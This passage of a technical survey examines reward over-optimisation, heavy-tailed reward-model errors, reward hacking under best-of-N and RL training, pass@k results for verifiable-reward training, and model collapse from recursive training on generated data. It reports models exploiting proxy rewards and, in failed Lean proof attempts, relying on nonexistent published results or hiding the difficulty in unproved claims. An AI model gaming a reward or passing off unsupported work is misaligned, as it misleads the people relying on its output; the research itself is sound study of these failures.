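Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-1,000, K is 5.9 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms). If data are plentiful, the ceiling is then 3.4 standard deviations, just above the 3.2 that a perfect judge achieves.

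More data raises the ceiling slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Finding much rarer and better answers therefore takes vastly more comparisons, at least if people label random pairs in advance. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

For methods that select among finished answers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to true reward rising and then falling: it can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

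### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the result of over-optimising an imperfect measure depends heavily on the size of its largest errors. "Tail" here means the extreme values of a number, such as the error in a score, not the improbable outputs of a model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(ct) × P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive c. Bell curves don't meet this condition, so they are light-tailed.

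To see the difference, keep V as before but let the error follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces far more extreme values:

| Score U | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error. The expected true value peaks at a score of a little over 3, then falls back towards 0, the value of a random output. So expected quality can rise and then fall as the score increases, even when the error is unrelated to quality.

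Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the expected true value without limit. If error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to the base model's level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

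A KL penalty can fail to prevent it. Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence is at most about:

(c/t) × log [c / (t × P(reward > t))]

For a heavy-tailed reward, this shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of outputs above it rises from one in a billion to 1%. This increases the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the probability rises from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10,000, and the same increase in average reward requires only 0.0024 nats. For a bell-curve reward with a standard deviation of 1, that increase would require at least 112 nats.

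In the second case, the new model behaves like the original 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its average true value barely changes unless the strange outputs are extremely good or bad. The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve true value.

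### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a smaller model (1.4 billion). Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The smaller model's scores for random token strings did too, but Starling's were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Selecting ordinary high-scoring answers would raise the average reward far more for the same KL divergence.

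These results suggest light-tailed error, but they don't establish it for today's much larger reward models, and a stronger search might have found worse outputs. Light-tailed error also doesn't by itself explain why the gold score fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true value weren't independent, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

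Independence is a demanding assumption, as one of the paper's examples shows. True values follow a standard bell curve. The program scores outputs worth between −1 and 1 with errors whose standard deviation is 2, and scores all others perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet a score above 4 is nearly 600 times as likely to come from an ordinary output with a lucky error as from an output really worth more than 4. Optimising for the score therefore suppresses excellent outputs by rewarding mediocre ones. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the outputs that pass approaches only 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need the least luck to pass. (The paper gives the limit as 0.)

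Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption. If true value and error jointly follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately:

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The expected true value always rises with m when true values vary more than errors do, but it can fall when errors vary more. If errors have twice the spread of true values and a correlation of −0.75 with them, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. So light tails alone don't make optimisation safe.

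Heavy tails can be worse still when errors depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by making large errors most common where true value is low. True value is never negative and averages 1 overall, but its average among outputs that score above a threshold falls towards 0 as the threshold rises. In one version, it is about 0.0025 for scores above 20.

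### Blander or stranger

Whether over-optimisation suppresses rare content depends on which outputs the measure overrates. Likelihood, when used as a measure of quality, overrates the most probable outputs. Translation systems that searched for the most probable text ended up producing empty translations, and people's ratings of GPT-2's continuations rose with likelihood and then fell, much like the gold scores in Gao's experiments. Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, adds a similar error to a learned reward.

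The best-of-1,000 example illustrates how strong this effect can be. Let X now be an answer's familiarity, which is unrelated to its quality but counts just as much. Half of all answers are less familiar than average, but they win only one in 1,001 contests. The winner's quality still averages 2.3, a level few answers reach.

The loss is greater if the best answers tend to be unfamiliar, as they might be when someone asks for an original story. If the correlation between familiarity and quality is −0.5, optimising the score starts to lower quality once familiarity is weighted more than twice as heavily as quality.

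Errors in a proxy reward can also hold a model at mediocre outputs even when they don't favour familiar ones. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall near a bad output, slowing progress towards the best one, if the bad output's proxy reward is above the model's starting average but below the best output's. The model hasn't exploited the reward in the usual sense, because the best output still scores higher.

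*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that errors among the best answers matter most, because the optimal model weights each answer by exp(reward/β). In one theoretical case, the proxy ranks every answer correctly except the top 10%, whose order it reverses. As the penalty β weakens, the model approaches answers at the 90th percentile, which are good but worse than everything else in the top tenth. Such errors are hard to avoid because the base model rarely produces excellent answers, so developers have few examples for teaching a reward model to tell them apart.

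Over-optimisation can also favour rare outputs, which is the opposite of losing the tail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that control robots, where taking more candidates increasingly favours those whose scores are too high. In the heavy-tail example, an output with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ becomes one that a user could see after 10,000 requests. Even stronger optimisation, though, could make this strange output so common that it displaces everything else.

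Protecting a model against strange outputs can make it blander. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers unlike those the reward model normally sees. It criticises an earlier cautious method for blocking answers that were slightly unusual but actually better.

Capping the reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it causes problems when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward gives a stock-trading program no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Likewise, if one story in a million is a masterpiece, a reward capped at "very good" gives a model no incentive to write masterpieces more often.

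Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to limit this drawback by adjusting caution to each prompt. Their method is less cautious when only a few answers score near the maximum, since one of those may be a real discovery, and more cautious when many do. (They call the second case "heavy-tailed", but Kwa and colleagues use the term differently.) The method improved results across a range of models in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests.

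### Losing the tail with a perfect reward

As Korbak and colleagues pointed out, maximising a reward can remove variety even when the reward has no error. If 1,000 people ask a model to name a new café, and the reward measures exactly how good each name is, a model that maximises the reward gives them all the same top-scoring name.

It is reasonable to call the reward imperfect because it ignored variety when people wanted different names, but almost any regrettable loss of variety would then count as a case of Goodhart's law, and that would hide a practical difference. More accurate scores would help if familiar names win because raters overrate them. But if one name wins because it really is slightly better, more accurate scores change nothing, and the developer has to reward variety across the whole set of answers or maximise the reward less strongly.

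## The view that optimisation with a checker brings out rare solutions

A program can check whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests, though not whether a café has the best possible name. Such checks provide the strongest case against the claim that optimisation removes whatever is rare. Whether an answer passes doesn't depend on how likely the model was to give it, so optimising for answers that pass differs from optimising for likelihood. It can find a correct answer that the model almost never gives, and training can then make that answer more common.

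### Searching with a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time. The checker picks out any correct ones, so nobody has to read all the attempts.

The checker has to be very reliable, though. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one.

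Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, comes close to this standard because its software verifies every logical step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, connected Lean to Google's Gemini models. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error messages to guide its next attempt. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and stopped work on the others after as many as 3,000 rounds. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A simpler version that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

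In failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved intermediate claim, or relied on published results that didn't exist. A human reader might have missed these gaps, but Lean doesn't accept a proof that has them. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For two of the Erdős problems, the system first proved statements that used the wrong notion of density. It solved both problems again after the researchers corrected the statements.

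### Training on the answers that pass

Search leaves the model unchanged, while training can make the model more likely to repeat the solutions it finds. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 9% of the time, a rare correct answer 1% of the time and wrong answers 90% of the time. Dymetman's filtered model keeps only the correct answers, so it gives the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10%.

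The rare answer is now ten times as likely as before. The common answer is still nine times as likely as the rare one, which follows from the formula for equal rewards. A user who draws ten answers has a 65% chance of seeing the rare one, up from 10%.

Filtering raises the probability of rare correct answers most on hard problems, where the model is seldom right to begin with. If the model was right half the time, filtering can only double the probability of a rare correct answer, but if it was right once in 1,000 attempts, filtering makes every correct answer 1,000 times likelier.

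Real training resembles this filtering. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that, in a simplified setting, the basic form of reward training with rewards of 1 and 0 has the same loss at each step as imitating only the correct answers the model has just produced. They studied a small model that finds routes through a network of 100 points. As the model improves, it can discover correct routes absent from its original training data and then learn from them.

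However, a training run samples only a few attempts at each problem. In eight attempts, the 9% answer appears at least once 53% of the time, and the 1% answer only 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that variety kept falling after the model had reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. Chance alone could cause this, because eight draws from the 90/10 mix miss the rare answer 43% of the time.

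### When base models overtake trained ones

The usual test of whether training has lost solutions is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve within 256 tries. Perfect filtering could never lower pass@k, because it raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem the model can solve.

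Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that training lowered pass@k at large k in practice. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained to give correct answers. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

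An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one mathematics benchmark, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

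They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95, which may have ruled out some rare solutions and so limits what the comparison can show. But when they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model, so training had done more than simply sharpen the output.

A model trained instead on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every k. The small model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it needed correct examples that it rarely or never produced by itself.

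Pass@k also does not measure the loss of rare solutions, because it counts solved problems rather than different solutions. A model that always gives the 9% answer and never the 1% answer still gets full credit.

### Can training reach what the base model never samples?

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit for current reward training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute this. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 7,500 mathematics problems, they saw the same crossover:

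| Pass@k | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap at k = 256 comes to two problems.

Chen and colleagues blame the crossover on training too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but can still narrow the model's answers. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

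Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and may succeed in the next batch without having learned anything.

A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so it had no correct answers to imitate. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which made it less likely and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model had not yet produced.

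When rewards are either 1 or 0, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that training needs some outside structure, such as a well-chosen order of problems, to get beyond the base model's limits, which it measures by pass@k at large k.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it solves a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts have less than a 1% chance of success. The same model already solves three-step problems 22% of the time. If training on those raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12%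 of the time. The base model already produced each step often, but it almost never produced the full solution.

This kind of improvement depends on where the model starts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which training succeeds if the base model picks the right step often enough, and otherwise settles on a poor solution. Wrong steps sometimes lead to the right answer, and the checker rewards them because it checks only the final answer, which is a weaker test than checking a whole proof. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that this happens in practice. On some problems, models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and the reasoning did not improve much during training.

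The newest results are mixed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally, where many attempts help most. But Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a run in which both pass@1 and pass@256 rose, from 58.0% to 61.3% and from 94.5% to 96.9% respectively.

Bangera and Gupta still interpret their result as sharpening, and say it proves that the knowledge was already in the base model. That is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems that the base model could solve in 256 attempts. It doesn't follow for the increase of 2.4 percentage points, because pass@256 can't distinguish solutions that were extremely rare before training from solutions that were effectively absent.

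Reward training can therefore reach solutions that the base model almost never samples, but standard methods often lose others. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Proofs that no earlier text contained

Proofs written by the leading models provide a different kind of evidence. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

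The determinant and the permanent are two quantities that can be computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, the determinant still subtracts some products, while the permanent adds them all. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large grid, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

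Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid using addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs came with versions that Lean can check.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof combines a variant of an existing theory with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. The proof was new even though its ingredients were in the literature, so it refutes the claim that systems trained to predict text can only reproduce what earlier text contained.

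Mathematicians expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, but another result contradicted what many of them believed. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n grids grows roughly as n to the power ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof that ω is 9/4, though he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it is 2. A system that simply gave the most common expert answer would have output 2.

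These successes took a lot of searching and selection. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. It is also unclear from the proofs how much reward training contributed and how much repeated attempts did.

These results also don't show that the same systems give varied answers to ordinary requests. An open problem needs only one valid proof, so a model that wrote the same proof every time would still have solved it. Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP used similar techniques, though this may be because few approaches work.

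Optimising with a checker helps writing only where a program can check the result. A developer could, for example, reward a model when a program confirms that its rewrite keeps every name and number in the original draft. Developers still depend on human raters and learned rewards for word choice, because no program can confirm that "briny" was the right word for the soup.

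## Rare content when models train on generated text

Even if a model hardly ever writes "briny", the next model can learn the word from cookbooks. If the next model learns from the first one's output instead, the word can be lost permanently. "Model collapse" is the degradation of successive models trained on earlier models' outputs. (Mode collapse, by contrast, happens within a single model.) Rare content can disappear through chance or through repeated sharpening, and larger samples reduce only the losses caused by chance.

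### Loss by chance

Suppose an item appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none contains the item is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If the item is missing, a second model that copies the frequencies in that sample will give it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it.

Suppose an item appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each model trains only on 1,000 sentences generated by the one before. The item's expected share doesn't fall, because samples with several copies make up for those with none. But after ten rounds, the item has vanished in about 84% of runs, and in the other 16% it averages about six copies per 1,000 sentences. Every run eventually ends with one item repeated forever. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov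 and colleagues, 2024) shows that an item's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so this one has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

Increasing the sample to 10,000 sentences cuts the chance of losing the item in the first round from 37% to 0.005%. A real language model never gives an item a probability of exactly zero, so a lost item could in principle return, though very rarely.

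### Loss by repeated sharpening

Suppose each model learns its training distribution perfectly but samples at a temperature of 0.5. With the 90/10 coin, the first model cuts the share of tails from 10% to 1.2%. A second model trained only on that output cuts it to 0.015%. Each round squares the odds against tails, which start at 9 to 1 and rise to 81 to 1, then 6,561 to 1, then about 43 million to 1 after a third round.

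When generation sharpens a model's probabilities towards likely text, a larger sample of that text doesn't bring back rare content. It only lets the next model copy the sharpened probabilities more accurately. Low temperature causes this sharpening, but beam search also favours likely text, as does reward training when raters prefer what is familiar.

### The experiment that made model collapse famous

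Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each 64-token block and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. In one version of the experiment, each round discarded the original articles. In the other, each round included a random 10% of them, and performance got only slightly worse.

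Later models increasingly generated text to which the first model assigned high probability, so part of the original tail was disappearing. But their output also had a new, longer tail of text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Improbable text in a late model's output can therefore be accumulated error rather than surviving rare content.

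All this text was generated with beam search, which looks for likely text, using a beam width of 5. The paper's mathematical argument concerns chance, so the experiment can't show how much chance and the search each contributed. The setup was also harsher than ordinary practice, since developers don't normally throw away most of their human text before training a new model.

### Why a fitted bell curve narrows

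The same paper proves that if someone fits a bell curve to n data points, draws n new points from it, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating the process, the curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The variance shrinks partly because the simplest estimate of it is biased. A sample's points are slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so with n points this estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true value. With 100 points, the variance falls by an average of 1% per round. But it collapses even with the corrected estimate that Shumailov and colleagues used, which is right on average.

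This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The factor averages 1, but a round of 1.5 and a round of 0.5 together leave 0.75 of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows so much in a few that the average over all runs stays the same. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that collapse is almost certain in such settings unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data are kept. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical run is what matters in practice, because developers can't afford to train many sequences of large models and average them.

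With 100 points per round, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. Values more than two original standard deviations above the curve's centre then make up 0.05% of the output, down from 2.3%. With a million points per round, the same loss would take about a million rounds.

### Keeping the real data

The main reply to these results is that new data is usually added to old data instead of replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters), starting with simple children's stories that served as the "real" data but were also written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and the next model was trained from scratch.

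When each new dataset replaced the last, the error on held-out stories rose every round, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Adding the new stories to all the earlier ones kept the error level or lowered it. Growing the dataset without keeping any original stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

They also worked out the error exactly for a simple linear model. If c is the first model's error, then after n rounds:

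Replacing: error = c × n

Accumulating: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds c/n² to the squared error, where c is the squared error after the first round. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 1.63c with accumulation, compared with 100c if each batch replaces the earlier data. With accumulation, it stays below π²c/6, or about 1.64c, however many rounds are run.

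A bounded average error doesn't guarantee that rare details survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, replacing the old data eventually made the model produce nearly the same face every time. Accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that adding generated data to the existing data can keep models close to the true distribution even as the real share of the data approaches zero. The proof relies on smoothness assumptions that they think neural networks roughly satisfy. They also construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though all the real data remain in the training set.

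Both studies add only generated data after the first round, whereas the web also gains new human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, include that text without assuming that anyone can tell it from AI text. For bell curves, the estimates eventually reach the truth with any fixed share of fresh real data, but they converge more slowly once over half of each new batch is synthetic. If 95% is synthetic, halving the squared error of the estimated mean eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when less than half is synthetic.

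### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers also disagree about what model collapse is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three require average error to rise, either catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit. The others are shrinking variance, a change in how much additional data helps, lost or merged modes, lost tails, and the appearance of invented content.

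Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result is collapse. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement highly unrealistic because developers don't delete the internet after training a model. They calculate that the number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data, in a simple model where only chance removes items. For a dataset as large as the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

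That is reassuring about total collapse but much less informative about the tail, because an item expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the sample. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some real tail data to be lost and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

### When the added text is sharpened or selected

The reassuring theorems about accumulation also assume that each model's outputs are faithful samples of what it learned. Suppose every model generates flips of the 90/10 coin at a temperature of 0.5, and an equal-sized batch of its output is added to all the earlier data. Tails make up 10% of the first training set, 1.2% of the tenth and about 0.12% of the hundredth. The loss is much slower than if new data replaced the old, but it doesn't stop.

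Fresh data can stop tails from disappearing. If half of each training set is new real tosses and half is the previous model's sharpened output, the share of tails in the training set settles at about 5%. The model's own sharpened output still contains only 0.3% tails.

Selecting which outputs to keep can have a similar effect to sharpening. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals and banks that can't pool their records and so check synthetic data against their own. A hospital that keeps only the synthetic patients most like its existing ones will discard realistic patients of kinds it rarely sees. For a bell curve, the researchers prove that repeatedly keeping the outputs closest to a fixed target makes the variance fall to zero, even when all earlier data remain. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then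 slow.

The problem is realistic for an isolated institution, although the proof assumes a very simple distribution and no fresh real data. It is less clear how far the problem applies to web text, which many people select in different ways. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) raises a related concern about languages and dialects with little text online. Automatic filters meant to remove AI text may remove real but uncommon language instead.

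*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a larger language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on accumulated synthetic data and measured its skills separately on school mathematics problems. Strong skills could improve further while weakly supported ones got worse, which an average score could hide.

### Diffusion models and fresh data

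Image generators can lose detail even when neither chance nor sharpening is the cause. The last noise-removing steps of a diffusion model are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early and leave a trace of noise. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), each new model trains on a mix of fresh real data and the previous model's output, and the leftover noise builds up even if every model learns perfectly.

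If a share α of the data is fresh, the process settles on a mixture in which a fraction α of the outputs has been blurred once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. The average number of blurrings is 1/α, which is two if half the data is fresh and ten if a tenth is. Fine structure fades first, and separate modes gradually merge. In theory, reducing the leftover noise towards zero over successive rounds stops the blur from compounding.

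Real models also make learning errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that when the errors in each round are small, fresh data shrink the effect of an error made m rounds ago to (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size, where α is the fresh fraction of the data. After five rounds, about 35% of the effect remains if 10% of the data are fresh, but only 0.1% remains if half are. In a 20-round test on artificial data, the outputs stayed stable with 90% fresh data. With 10%, they scattered instead of narrowing, so a wider spread of outputs doesn't prove that the original variety has survived.

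An unlabelled mix of real and generated data resembles what a developer might collect from the web. But in both papers each round discards the earlier data, which makes the setup harsher than keeping it and adding new data.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare mode

These theories mostly describe what happens after many rounds of training, but a developer may want to know whether a particular kind of output will survive the next few. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to forecast this without running the whole sequence of training rounds each time.

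Their test cases use 128 training examples per round, some real and some from the previous model. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set.
2. Train separate models on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how often each model produces the rare kind.
3. Combine the two to follow the probabilities through six rounds.

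A rare mode counted as lost if its core, meaning its most typical examples, fell below half its real share. On artificial two-dimensional data, the forecast probability of loss was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of model tested. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion sampler DDIM, it was off by 16.4 points. That model's errors grew from round to round, and training only single rounds couldn't reveal this growth.

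The researchers also tested the method on small pictures of clothing, where T-shirts were the common kind and bags were the rare kind, at 20%. In one setting, each round used 72 real images and 56 generated ones, and they added noise to the generated images' internal codes. The method predicted a 34.6% chance of losing the core, and the core was lost in 35.4% of runs.

After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to an average of 57% of their real share, compared with 82% without the added noise. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that passed for bags and made typical bags less typical, so counting bags alone would have missed the loss.

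Each round uses only 128 examples, so chance matters far more than it would in training a large language model, and earlier data don't accumulate. The method also has to be recalibrated for each new kind of distortion. Someone has to define the rare mode in advance, such as bags in a collection of clothing pictures, so the method can't estimate the risk to a rare word or idea that nobody thought to track.

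## How much variety is lost, and how much of it was error

To measure how much variety current models have lost, researchers must first decide when two answers count as different. Most do this with embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. A model's variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its answers to the same prompt.

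### Three lines of Olmo models

Karouzos and colleagues used this score to follow the Olmo 3 models through post-training, testing 13 saved versions with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model, three were stages of Think, which reasons before it answers, and three were stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six were versions of RL-Zero, which the developers made by applying reward training directly to the base model. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested opinions. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers.

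This table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reward training | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The first two rows aren't independent, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model. That step restored some of the variety Think had lost, probably because Instruct's examples came from more sources. Preference training then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left.

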